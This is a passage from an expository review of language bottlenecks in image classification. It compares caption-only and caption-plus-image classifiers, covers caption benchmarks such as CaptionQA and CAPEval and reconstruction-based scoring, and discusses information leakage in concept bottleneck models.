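Seven disaster types are easier to tell apart in words than ImageNet's 1,000 classes or 200 species of bird. Yamaguchi and Nishida tested their captioners on these harder tasks with two kinds of BERT-based classifier, one that received only the text and one that also received image features. For the BLIP versions, they trained the captioner as well as the classifier, using the penalty that keeps captions close to ordinary English. For LLaVA, they trained only small sets of added weights in its language model. The results are averages of three runs.

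| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, BLIP, frozen | 10.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Text, BLIP, trained | 18.3% | 19.5% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| Text, LLaVA-1.5, frozen | 64.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% | 59.2% |
| Text, LLaVA-1.6, trained | 73.7% | 82.3% | 86.7% | 68.6% |
| Text and image, BLIP, trained | 67.8% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 74.1% |
| Text and image, LLaVA-1.6, trained | 74.4% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 82.1% |
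| Image, BLIP's encoder, fine-tuned | 65.2% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 77.9% |

The LLaVA-1.6 rows are for the version built on the language model Vicuna. A version built on Mistral scored within about 1.6 points of it in the text-only tests.

With BLIP, removing the image features lowered accuracy by about 50 points on ImageNet and aircraft and about 62 on birds and cars. With LLaVA, the drop was only 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on birds, but 7.2 on cars and 13.4 on aircraft. The drop may be smaller for birds than for aircraft because many bird species differ in colours and markings that have common names, while aircraft variants can differ in proportions that are hard to describe. LLaVA may also recognise more of the birds and write their names, in which case classification from the text would be accurate even if the text contained little description.

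On ImageNet, LLaVA's text alone beat the image classifier by 8.5 points, but its 65.2 percent accuracy would be low for an image classifier on this dataset. Yamaguchi and Nishida fine-tuned BLIP's image encoder for only five epochs (passes through the training images) and didn't test the encoder that LLaVA uses. In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) trained 15 standard image classifiers on ImageNet from scratch for 300 epochs. Without any help from text, these reached between 75.3 and 81.9 percent.

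Nauen and colleagues also fine-tuned seven of their networks on the finer-grained datasets, which gives a second comparison for the text-only results.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.6 text only | Seven image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 78.2–82.9% |
| Cars | 86.7% | 88.8–91.3% |
| Aircraft | 68.6% | 71.7–78.4% |

The text-only system beat six of the seven image classifiers on birds but did worse than all seven on cars and aircraft. These image classifiers had trained only on ImageNet and the dataset in question, while LLaVA had learned from far more images and text. A fair test of the bottleneck would compare LLaVA's text with a classifier built on LLaVA's own image features, as Bucher and colleagues did in 2018 when they gave the same VGG-19 features to both sides of their comparison. Yamaguchi and Nishida's combined classifier comes closest to such a test, and it was more accurate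 than the text-only classifier on all four datasets.

However, a strict bottleneck with LLaVA did beat Label-free CBM, a common interpretable alternative. Label-free CBM is a concept bottleneck model whose concept list is written automatically. Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested it with concepts from GPT-3, and it reached 64.3 percent on ImageNet, 77.7 on birds, 77.9 on cars and 44.5 on aircraft. The text-only LLaVA system scored higher on all four, by 24 points on aircraft, though it again had the advantage of a larger pretrained model.

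### Why do BLIP captions score 10 percent in one study and 43 in another?

Yamaguchi and Nishida report 10.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet for text from a frozen BLIP, while Saifullah and colleagues report 42.8 percent for BLIP's ordinary captions. Both systems are strict bottlenecks and use a BLIP model fine-tuned for captioning. Nauen and colleagues provide a third result, with captions from a different model, CoCa.

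| Study | Captioner, frozen | Text classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and Nishida | BLIP | BERT, trained with its output layer | 10.0% |
| Saifullah and colleagues | BLIP | Average of word vectors, trained linear layer | 42.8% |
| Nauen and colleagues | CoCa | Frozen BERT, trained linear layer | 53.1% |

A more powerful text classifier doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because BERT gave the lower accuracy although it can use word order and context, which an average of word vectors discards. With CoCa's captions, even a frozen BERT reached 53.1 percent.

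The captions may differ. Saifullah and colleagues' captions all begin with "a picture of", and some are ungrammatical, such as "a picture of there are three people standing together in a lab". Yamaguchi and Nishida's examples are longer and more fluent. Their lynx caption says that a cat is walking through grass in the woods at night. The two studies evidently used different settings and perhaps different sizes of BLIP. But the study with the more fluent captions reported the lower accuracy, and nothing in the examples suggests that its captions contain so much less information about the class.

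Training is a more likely cause. Yamaguchi and Nishida train their method's classifier on Gumbel-softmax blends, and at the starting temperature of 10, each blend covers much of the vocabulary. That would teach BERT little about real captions. They don't say whether they also trained the classifier for frozen BLIP on such blends.

Even if it did, the blending can't be the whole explanation. The temperature after i training steps is

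τ = 10 · exp(−0.0001 · i),

which falls to 0.1 after about 46,000 steps. With 32 images per step, five epochs of ImageNet take about 200,000 steps. The classifier would therefore have received something close to single words for the last three-quarters of training. The learning rate is highest near the start, so the blends could have done lasting damage to BERT's pretrained weights, but no experiment has tested this. It is also hard to reconcile with the 64.0 percent for frozen LLaVA, unless the LLaVA experiments used a different procedure.

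The known differences between the studies therefore don't explain the 33-point gap. The higher figure is still the better guide to what BLIP captions contain, because a classifier can fail to use information in its input, but it can't be right 43 percent of the time on 1,000 classes unless the information is there. The 10.0 percent figure then mostly reflects a failure of the text classifier, and the improvement from BLIP to LLaVA is smaller than the jump from 10.0 to 64.0 percent suggests.

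This reasoning applies less to the fine-grained datasets. The caption "A bird perched on a wire fence" doesn't help to choose among 200 species, so 5.5 percent is believable for birds. On ImageNet, a caption that mentions the main object often narrows the choice of label considerably.

Yamaguchi and Nishida's appendix contains at least one probable error, which is another reason to be cautious about individual figures. It lists 77.9 percent on cars for frozen BLIP with image features, while the main results list 80.5 percent. The appendix figure and the CLIP-Score beside it exactly match those for Label-free CBM, so they probably come from the wrong row.

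### Results from 2026

Nauen and colleagues reached 53.1 percent accuracy from captions, well below their image classifiers, and concluded that captions lack the detail needed for accurate recognition. But the captions averaged only 12.6 words, and they trained only one layer. A fully trained text classifier had already exceeded 70 percent using text from LLaVA, so the conclusion about missing detail applies more to short captions than to text in general.

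Their main experiment uses Mu and colleagues' idea of language as a training aid. An image network learns to match the vector of each training image's caption while it learns the classes, and receives no text at test time. This raised ImageNet accuracy for all 15 networks, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. Using the class names as the text didn't help, so the benefit came from what the captions add to the label. For someone who only wants accuracy, this is a better use of captions than a bottleneck, but it gives a person nothing to read when the system classifies an image.

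Cagliyan and colleagues tested a strict bottleneck with more recent captioners, on ImageNet, birds, flowers, food and two sets of small photographs. A frozen Qwen3-VL model writes the captions, and the researchers fine-tune RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify them. The captioner has 8 billion parameters for ImageNet and 2 billion for the other datasets. Each image gets several captions, sampled at different temperatures. If caption k gives class c the score zₖ(c), the final score is the average over K captions:

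z(c) = (1/K) Σₖ zₖ(c)

Suppose three captions give "sparrow" scores of 2, 3 and −1, and "finch" scores of 1, 1 and 2. Both classes average 1.33, so one bad caption cancels the evidence from two good ones. With five captions, a single mistake would usually matter less. The number of captions, K, is 5 for most of the datasets and 3 for ImageNet. Averaging makes the system less sensitive to any one caption, but someone checking a decision has to read all of them. RoBERTa accepts up to 512 tokens per caption, so five captions could contain as many as 2,560 tokens.

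This system's accuracy is harder to compare with LLaVA's because class names and broader category names were removed from its captions. Removing them makes the task harder but gives a better measure of how accurately images can be classified from description alone. The removal is reported for the five smaller datasets, but it is unclear whether it was also applied to ImageNet's captions.

Cagliyan and colleagues describe their accuracy as highly competitive with concept bottleneck models that work from images. A text-only system could match such a model and still make many more mistakes than an ordinary image classifier. In Yamaguchi and Nishida's tests, one of these models, Label-free CBM, scored 33 points below the fine-tuned image encoder on aircraft and 12 points below it on cars.

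None of these comparisons includes medical images. In 2024, Udo and Koshinaka named knee x-rays and birds as the next tests for language bottlenecks, but text-only results of the kind described here have since been published only for birds. Success with birds is a poor basis for predicting results on x-rays, because captioned web images include many birds, while general captioners are trained on few x-rays with expert descriptions. Nauen and colleagues warn that general-purpose captioners may describe medical images inaccurately, and a classifier behind a strict bottleneck would have no other information to correct the error.

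## What does the text leave out?

A classifier behind a strict bottleneck can't use a detail that the text leaves out. Details get lost for four reasons. Suppose a robot's camera shows a mug on a kitchen counter.

A caption may leave out a detail because the captioner couldn't detect it. If the system shrinks a photograph of a mug until a hairline crack is less than a pixel wide, no instruction would get the crack into the caption.

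A caption may omit details that the captioning model detected. For example, the model might write only "a mug on a counter", even though it could report which way the handle points if asked. A robot that has to pick up the mug needs that information.

The captioner may write something false. Researchers call this hallucination when the text describes things the image doesn't contain. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, give the example of a caption that describes a page with four columns of car listings as a two-column grid. Checking only whether the caption mentions a grid of cars would miss the mistake.

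Finally, the detail may be hard to put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could write a description that would let a stranger do it.

Asking the captioner about the image directly helps distinguish details it can't detect from those it detects but leaves out of the caption. If it correctly answers a question about a missing detail, it could detect that detail.

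### Thirty-three thousand questions about captions

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CaptionQA*, made this comparison with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images, about 50 per image. The images are natural photographs, documents, product images from online shops, and scenes a robot might encounter. A vision-language model first writes a caption without access to the questions. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers the questions from the caption alone. It can also choose "cannot answer from the caption".

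The researchers listed the information that applications need from each kind of image, such as a product's material or whether an object is within a robot's reach. Three OpenAI models wrote questions from these lists and the images. The researchers removed questions that a language model could answer without the image, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the rest from the image. Questions for which both models chose the intended answer went straight into the benchmark, which reduced the number needing human review by more than 90 percent. People corrected or discarded the others.

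A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer 0. For a question with K options, "cannot answer" earns

1/K + 0.05.

With four options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that random guessing earns on average. With two options it is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The rule favours a caption that leaves something out over one that misleads the reader. An empty caption would earn about 30 percent on four-option questions, so the scale doesn't start at zero. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 33.8 percent overall, and the reader could answer almost nothing from most of its captions.

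GPT-5 had the highest score, 90.3 percent, when the prompt was "Describe this image in detail." The next table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the reader answered from its caption, compared with answering from the image. The losses are measured in plain accuracy, which gives no credit for "cannot answer".

| Captioner | Natural | Documents | Products | Robot scenes | Average |
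|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

The three proprietary models, at the top, lost 9 to 16 points on average, and the four open models lost 11 to 32. Every model lost the most on robot scenes. All but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least on products, and Claude lost only 0.3 points less on documents than on products.

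The paper's abstract claims that models "nearly identical" on ordinary image questions differ by up to 32 percent in the usefulness of their captions, but the detailed results don't support this. The 32-point difference is between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision, which already differ by about 9 points when they answer from the image. The closest pair that Yang and colleagues describe is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, which are 1.1 points apart with the image and 17.2 points apart with captions. That difference is still large, and it shows that a model's ability to answer questions about images poorly predicts how much it will write down in a caption.

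GPT-5 answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly from the image, so it could see nearly all the details that its captions failed to convey. Even on the robot scenes, it was right 98 percent of the time with the image and 84 percent with the caption. But GPT-5 also helped to write and approve the questions, which favoured ones it could answer, so the benchmark contains few details that GPT-5 can't see. It also can't contain details that are hard to put into words, because every correct answer is a short phrase in a list of options. At least for GPT-5, the benchmark mostly measures what the captioner omitted or got wrong.

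On natural photographs, spatial subjects were the most difficult, with average scores across all 24 models of 45 percent for distance and 52 percent for orientation. The averages were 55 percent for texture and material, 75 percent for colour and size, and 88 percent for the type of scene. In robot scenes, the reader couldn't answer 37 percent of the questions about objects and their properties.

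These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. CaptionQA's leaderboard lists 24 models, all entered on 19 November 2025. Ji and colleagues trained a newer captioner from Qwen3-VL-8B and report that it scored highest on average among the methods they compared on caption-based question answering. This shows that training can still improve such captions, but it doesn't measure how much the captions of the strongest 2026 models still leave out.

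### Omissions and mistakes

An omission and a mistake affect a classifier differently. If a caption doesn't mention a bird's eye colour, the classifier has to rely on the other evidence. If the caption gives the wrong colour, it points to the wrong species. The detailed results in *CaptionQA*'s supplement make it possible to estimate how common each problem is. These are the rates for GPT-5's captions:

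| Images | Correct | "Cannot answer" | Wrong (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 86.7% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Documents | 90.1% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Products | 93.8% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Robot scenes | 84.2% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The last column is approximate. For some weak captioners, the published rates for correct answers and "cannot answer" add up to more than 100 percent, so the two categories evidently overlap. A wrong answer may also come from an error by the reader rather than the caption. Still, omissions seem to be a larger problem than mistakes in natural photographs, while the reverse seems true in documents. This is plausible because a caption that transcribes a table has many chances to copy a number incorrectly.

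Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, measure the two problems separately. They had people write long descriptions of 300 images and split each description into a list of individual facts. A language model then marks each fact as correct in the caption, incorrect or not mentioned. Writing these counts as N₊, N₋ and N₀, the two scores are

coverage = (N₊ + N₋) / (N₊ + N₋ + N₀)
precision = N₊ / (N₊ + N₋).

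An example published with *CAPEval* compares two captions of an image with ten facts. The longer caption mentions nine facts but gets two wrong, so its coverage is 90 percent and its precision is 78 percent. The shorter one mentions only five but gets them all right, for 50 percent coverage and 100 percent precision. If each fact were a four-option question in CaptionQA, a correct fact would earn 1 point, an omitted fact 0.3 and a wrong fact 0. The longer caption would then earn 7.3 points and the shorter one 6.5. With one more mistake, the longer caption would earn 6.3, less than the shorter one.

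The open captioners that Liu and colleagues tested had coverage of 41 to 69 percent and precision of 45 to 86 percent, and higher coverage didn't consistently come with higher precision. The smallest InternVL3.5 model, with 1 billion parameters, covered slightly more than the one with 8 billion (48.3 against 46.5 percent) but was less reliable. When Liu and colleagues trained other models on the captions, coverage better predicted how well those models understood images, and precision better predicted how well they generated them. These results concern captions as training data, so they don't show which score matters more when a caption replaces the image.

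Suppose a classifier that reads only captions must distinguish two equally likely species that differ only in eye colour. If the caption never mentions the eyes, the classifier will be right 50 percent of the time. If the caption always gives their colour and is right 80 percent of the time, so is the classifier. An unreliable statement can therefore raise accuracy, as long as it is right more often than chance. But a person checking a decision may not trust such a caption, because one in five would give the wrong eye colour and the person could not tell which ones without the images.

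Training a captioner with rewards for answering questions produces more informative text, but *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has introduced.

Both benchmarks probably undercount hallucinations. CaptionQA includes questions about likely confusions, such as wolf with husky or snow with white sand, and the models average 85 percent on this category. Yang and colleagues take this score as evidence that captioners avoid false claims. But if a caption mentions a cat that isn't in the image, the score stays the same unless one of the questions is about that cat. Precision in CAPEval has the same limitation because its formula includes only facts on the list.

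### Longer captions and lists of topics

Asking for more text is the obvious remedy for omissions. Yang and colleagues compared four prompts: one for a very short caption, one for a detailed description, one for a very long and detailed caption, and one that listed the topics to cover. The table gives overall scores, including the credit for "cannot answer".

| Captioner | Very short | Detailed | Very long | List of topics |
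|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.9% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 60.9% | 84.3% | 85.8% | 76.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3% | 79.6% | 80.1% | 65.3% |

The very short captions averaged 21 words, the detailed ones 317 and the very long ones 471, though the supplement gives 22, 356 and 510. Going from 21 to 317 words raised scores by an average of 33.8 points across the 25 question categories, while the next 154 words added only 0.35 points. Even a 317-word caption takes more than a minute to read, and that is for one image.

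Longer captions also create more chances for error. On spatial questions about natural photographs, the very long captions let the reader answer 43.9 percent more of the questions than the very short ones, but accuracy rose by only 35.3 points, so roughly one in five of the additional answers was wrong. On questions about whether an object was present, the reader answered only 5 percent more of them, while accuracy rose by 27 points, so the longer text mainly corrected wrong answers.

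Yang and colleagues distinguish two causes of omission. In what they call a verbalization bottleneck, the captioner has the information but doesn't write enough of it down. They see this in document structure and in the text on products, where the detailed prompt raised scores by 41 to 56 points. In an information bottleneck, even longer captions lack the details. They put robot scenes in this group because some categories gained as little as 6 points, and they conclude that these scenes require visual understanding beyond current models.

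The evidence for this second conclusion is weak. The activity in a robot scene was one of the categories that gained least, but its average score with the detailed prompt was 82.5 percent, the highest of any robot category. A very short caption often names the activity already, so there is less to gain. GPT-5 was 98 percent accurate on robot scenes when given the image, so it could recognize most of the details its captions left out.

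Listing the topics in the prompt produced the longest captions, at about 650 words, but scores were lower than with the very long captions in 23 of the 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average. The largest drop, 33.1 points, was for specialized content in documents, such as the key figures in a financial report. In a published example, GPT-5 wrote a short, uninformative phrase for each topic, as if filling in a form.

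The supplement suggests another explanation: the list leads captioners to invent details, which the reader then detects as unreliable. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because the reader can't see the image and has little way to detect inventions. For GPT-5's captions of documents, accuracy fell from 89.1 to 65.4 percent, while "cannot answer" responses rose from 3.1 to 24.1 percent. Most of the lost answers were therefore missing from the captions.

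Cagliyan and colleagues' caption bottleneck also gives its captioner a checklist, so this result is a reason for caution in classification. It is only indirect evidence about their method, because a language model wrote their checklist for one dataset, while CaptionQA's lists covered a whole domain with general entries such as "Attribute" and "Color". A checklist that names a few specific features of birds may work much better. This uncertainty is a reason to test a checklist against a plain request for detail before relying on it.

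### Rebuilding the picture

Another way to find out what a text has lost is to generate an image from it and compare that image with the original. *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds this comparison into training. Its system is an autoencoder in which one model compresses an image into text and another, a pretrained text-to-image generator, reconstructs the image from that text. The resulting text includes many of the image's contents and reads like a scrambled caption. Other image generators and text-only chatbots can use it too, which suggests that the words largely keep their usual meanings.

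Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, use reconstruction to score ordinary captions. They don't compare pixels, since moving an object slightly can change many pixels without changing what the picture shows. Instead, the generator Qwen-Image draws a new picture from the caption, and a vision-language model performs existing benchmark tasks with the new picture in place of the original. For n benchmarks, with J(Î, Dᵢ) for the judge's performance on benchmark Dᵢ using the rebuilt images Î, the score is

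S = (1/n) Σᵢ J(Î, Dᵢ).

The table shows four of the ten benchmarks and the overall average.

| Benchmark | Original image | Rebuilt from BLIP | Rebuilt from Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, general questions | 84.0 | 66.9 | 80.7 |
| OCRVQA, questions about text | 54.4 | 20.7 | 49.6 |
| OCRBench, reading text | 68.5 | 7.0 | 30.6 |
| RefCOCO, locating objects | 36.5 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| Average of all ten | 52.3 | 28.2 | 43.7 |

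Pictures rebuilt from Qwen3-VL's captions worked almost as well as the originals for general questions, but scores on OCRBench fell by more than half. Performance also fell on locating objects, where the correct answer is a position in the image. A caption may mention that a dog is on the left, but it seldom includes the dog's coordinates. Of the tasks tested, this one comes closest to measuring the loss of details that are hard to put into words.

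Some of this loss comes from the image generator, which may misspell words that the caption quotes correctly or mirror a layout that the caption describes accurately. In CaptionQA, where the reader works from the text, using GPT-5's captions of documents lowered the score by only 6.7 points. The generator also has to draw something wherever the caption gives no detail. If a caption mentions "a bird", the rebuilt picture will show a bird with a particular eye colour, and the judge may answer confidently about that colour, whereas a text reader can reply "cannot answer".

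Drawing the picture may also hide differences between captions. Tang and colleagues made a smaller test with about 15 questions for each of 7,000 images. Six vision-language models released since LLaVA-1.6 scored between 59.8 and 62.6 on it, but between 58.2 and 70.1 in the researchers' own run of CaptionQA. (That run uses a different scale from the official leaderboard, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 75.3 instead of 66.0.) The two tests use different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

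Even with a perfect generator, reconstructing an image well would require different details from classifying it well. The red eye that distinguishes a western grebe might cover only 100 of a photograph's 250,000 pixels, so a caption that describes the water and sky accurately could produce a very similar picture of the wrong species. The caption "a western grebe" is enough to classify the bird, but it doesn't specify the pose, the background or where the bird is in the frame. Tang and colleagues use benchmark tasks, which reduces the weight given to large areas of background, but those tasks still differ from choosing among 200 species.

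### Which losses matter to a classifier?

In principle, a text can leave out most of what these tests measure and still contain enough information to determine the label. A caption that loses 9 points over 50 varied questions might lose nothing on the one question that decides the class.

The average loss covers many details, but a particular classifier may need the same few for every image. For example, GPT-5's captions might usually name the room a robot is in but rarely mention how far away a cup is. They would then work well for sorting scenes by room but badly for sorting them by whether the cup is within reach. Classification results fit this pattern, since LLaVA's text was almost enough by itself on ImageNet but not on aircraft.

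A caption written before the task is chosen reflects what the captioner thinks is important. Tang and colleagues give two captions for the same picture. One describes a grey tabby cat with yellow eyes touching a black-and-white soccer ball. The other puts the cat to the left of the ball, reaching out a paw to tap it. Both are good captions, but the first leaves out the cat's position relative to the ball, and the second doesn't describe its coat.

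General captions are most likely to omit details that are small, ordinary or spatial. They can also fail to mention that a feature is absent. A bird guide may separate two species by whether they have a wing bar, but few people would mention that a bird has no wing bar unless they knew the caption would be used to tell those species apart.

Suppose two equally likely classes differ in one such detail, and a general caption mentions it correctly 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it out. If omissions are equally common in both classes, the classifier will be right

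0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent

of the time. Suppose also that an answerer gets the detail right 90 percent of the time when asked. Asking whenever the caption doesn't mention it would raise accuracy to

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 93 percent.

The gain would be smaller if omissions were informative. If a captioner mentions eyes only when they are red, a caption that doesn't mention them is evidence that they are another colour. A trained text classifier can learn this, but a person reading the caption probably wouldn't.

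The CaptionQA results support asking questions directly. GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time when it looked at images of documents and answered questions one at a time. When the reader had only captions, written from a prompt that listed topics in advance, it was right 65 percent of the time. This comparison gives direct questions an advantage, because they were more specific than the topics and came with answer options. They were also written by models that had seen the image, so they were about details that were there. A questioner without the image would waste some questions on details that were not.

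Questions have another advantage over captions when there are many classes. Each pair of bird species may differ in a different feature, so a general caption would have to describe all of those features. A dialog can focus on the features that separate the remaining candidates. The system with 312 bird questions did this and needed about 15 of them.

A question can recover a detail that the captioner saw but didn't write down. It can't help much with the crack in the mug if the answerer can't see it either, and an answerer that miscounted the columns of car listings may repeat the wrong number. When a shape is hard to describe, a comparison such as "Is the bill longer than the head?" can capture part of it with an easy answer. That may be enough to separate two birds, though probably not to recognise a friend. Answering new questions also requires the image, so if an archive keeps only its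 captions, nobody can later use questions to sort the pictures by a detail the captions omit.

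## Does the decision really rest on what the words say?

Even a caption that contains every detail the classifier needs can mislead a reader, if the classifier reached its answer in some other way. The usual reply is that a bottleneck rules this out by design. Koh and colleagues make the argument for concept bottleneck models, whose predictions rely on the image "entirely through the bottleneck". In a strict language bottleneck, the predicted class ŷ is likewise a function of the text T alone:

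ŷ = f(T).

Two photographs with the same caption must get the same class, so retouching a photograph can't change its class without changing its caption. An explanation written after the classification doesn't guarantee this.

A text bottleneck guarantees that the classifier's decision depends only on the text, as long as no image features reach the classifier by another path. The guarantee covers the text only as a string of symbols, so the words may help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. It also doesn't cover how the captioner produced the text, so if the captioner has already named the class, a reader learns nothing about why it chose that class.

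### When the classifier also receives the image

Yamaguchi and Nishida tested how much their bird classifier, which received image features as well as captions, depended on the captions. They left the trained system unchanged and replaced every caption at test time, once with random tokens of the same length and once with a human-written description.

| Text given to the classifier | Bird accuracy |
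|---|---|
| Generated caption | 81.0% |
| Random tokens | 44.4% |
| Human description | 82.2% |

They conclude that the caption is a reliable explanation because the prediction largely depends on its content. The drop of almost 37 points shows that the text matters. But the image features were enough to classify nearly half of the photographs correctly despite the nonsense text beside them, whereas guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5 percent of the time. Someone reading a caption can't tell whether the image features alone would have been enough for its photograph.

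The drop may also exaggerate how much the classifier uses the captions. The classifier hadn't trained on random tokens, so they could disrupt its use of the image features. Two of Yamaguchi and Nishida's other results suggest this. A classifier that received only the trained captions was right 19.5 percent of the time, so the captions seem to hold too little information to account for a 37-point loss. The version whose captions collapsed during training still reached 61.9 percent, perhaps because its classifier had learned to handle nonsense captions.

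The human descriptions raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, which Yamaguchi and Nishida call a large improvement. The result still supports them, though not because of its size. People don't know any private code that the captioner and classifier might have developed, so the classifier can evidently work with ordinary English. But any fluent sentence about a bird might work just as well.

One can test whether a classifier relies on what a caption says by giving each photograph a fluent caption of a different bird. Nishida and colleagues ran a few-shot test of this kind with a classifier that also received image features. It did slightly worse with other photographs' descriptions than with none, so it was using what the descriptions said, but it kept most of its accuracy even when they were wrong.

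### Words that help for reasons other than their meaning

Removing the side path doesn't prevent leakage. Researchers have studied leakage mainly in concept bottleneck models, where the classifier usually receives a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed all the fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits. They then trained one network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network to predict from these scores whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts is always no, which can't help distinguish odd from even, so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

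The scores helped because they varied from digit to digit. The probability of "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reflects the image's general appearance. One digit might score 0.02 for "four" and another 0.001, and the second network can learn which scores tend to go with even digits.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

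I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the class, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ their probabilities. This is the information that the probabilities add about the class once the plain answers are known. In the digit experiment the plain answers never vary, so H(y | c) is 1 bit, and everything the scores reveal is leakage. An accuracy of 69 percent implies at least 0.11 bits.

Training the two networks together makes leakage worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, graded arthritis in knee x-rays with models that had only one of the usual ten concepts. They compared these with an oracle, a model given the concept's true value. The table gives the range of errors across the ten choices of concept.

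| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Networks trained independently | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle, true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When the networks trained together, the score for any single concept predicted the grade almost as well as the scores for ten, and much better than that concept's true value did, so the score must have carried other information about the grade. Independent training gave errors close to the oracle's. But Mahinpei and colleagues' digit networks also trained separately and still leaked, so separate training removes the incentive to leak but doesn't always prevent leakage.

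*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to the use of probabilities, which suggests rounding each one to yes or no as a fix. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than intended. They made meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values and recording which side of each plane an image fell on. The task was again to separate odd digits from even ones.

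| Number of random concepts | Accuracy, yes or no | Accuracy, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels was 99 percent accurate. Classification from the probabilities came closer to this than classification from the plain answers, but even the plain answers to 100 meaningless questions gave far better accuracy than guessing. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses the meaning of its concepts.

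A classifier can work as well with random words as with meaningful descriptions. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score bird photographs against a list of phrases, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, random combinations of English words did as well as attributes written by GPT-3. Random phrases were still competitive at 256, but their accuracy fell sharply at 64.

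Linear algebra explains why 512 is enough. CLIP represents an image as a vector V of 512 numbers, and each phrase as another such vector. If the phrase vectors are the rows of a matrix M, and one ignores a rescaling by the length of V, the scores are s = MV. When no phrase vector is a combination of the others, M has an inverse, and

V = M⁻¹s.

The scores then determine the whole image vector. In two dimensions, suppose the image is (3, 1) and two random words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the image exactly, whatever the words mean. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases work well because their vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

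With fewer phrases, some of the image is lost and the choice of words starts to matter. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did better than random words in small sets but worse in large ones, because their vectors are too alike. Yan and colleagues also developed a method to search for useful attributes, which reached 60.3 percent accuracy on the 200 species with only 32 attributes.

### Does generated text leak too?

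Most of these results depend on exact numerical scores, which a strict language bottleneck removes. The text classifier either receives the word "racket" or doesn't, so the difference between scores of 0.02 and 0.001 is lost. The argument about 512 random words doesn't apply either, because it needs an exact score for every word. Systems that weight words by the captioner's confidence, such as Nishida and colleagues', are an exception.

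Joint training does affect captions in the same way as concept scores. When a captioner learns from the classifier's errors, training favours any signal in the wording that the classifier can learn. The finding about random yes-or-no concepts also applies to captions, because a caption contains many small choices, such as whether to mention a fence. If CLIP Interrogator adds the irrelevant phrase "movie poster" to captions of floods more often than to captions of fires, a text classifier can use the phrase to recognise floods. Udo and Koshinaka's accuracy figures can't show whether this happened.

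The closest evidence from real captions involves picking out an image rather than classifying it. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) used sets of ten nearly identical video frames, from which a reader, either a person or a CLIP-based retrieval system, had to find the one a caption described. Some captions came from people who had seen all ten frames and described what was distinctive about one. Others came from ClipCap, a captioning model that received only the target frame.

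| Reader | Human captions | ClipCap captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

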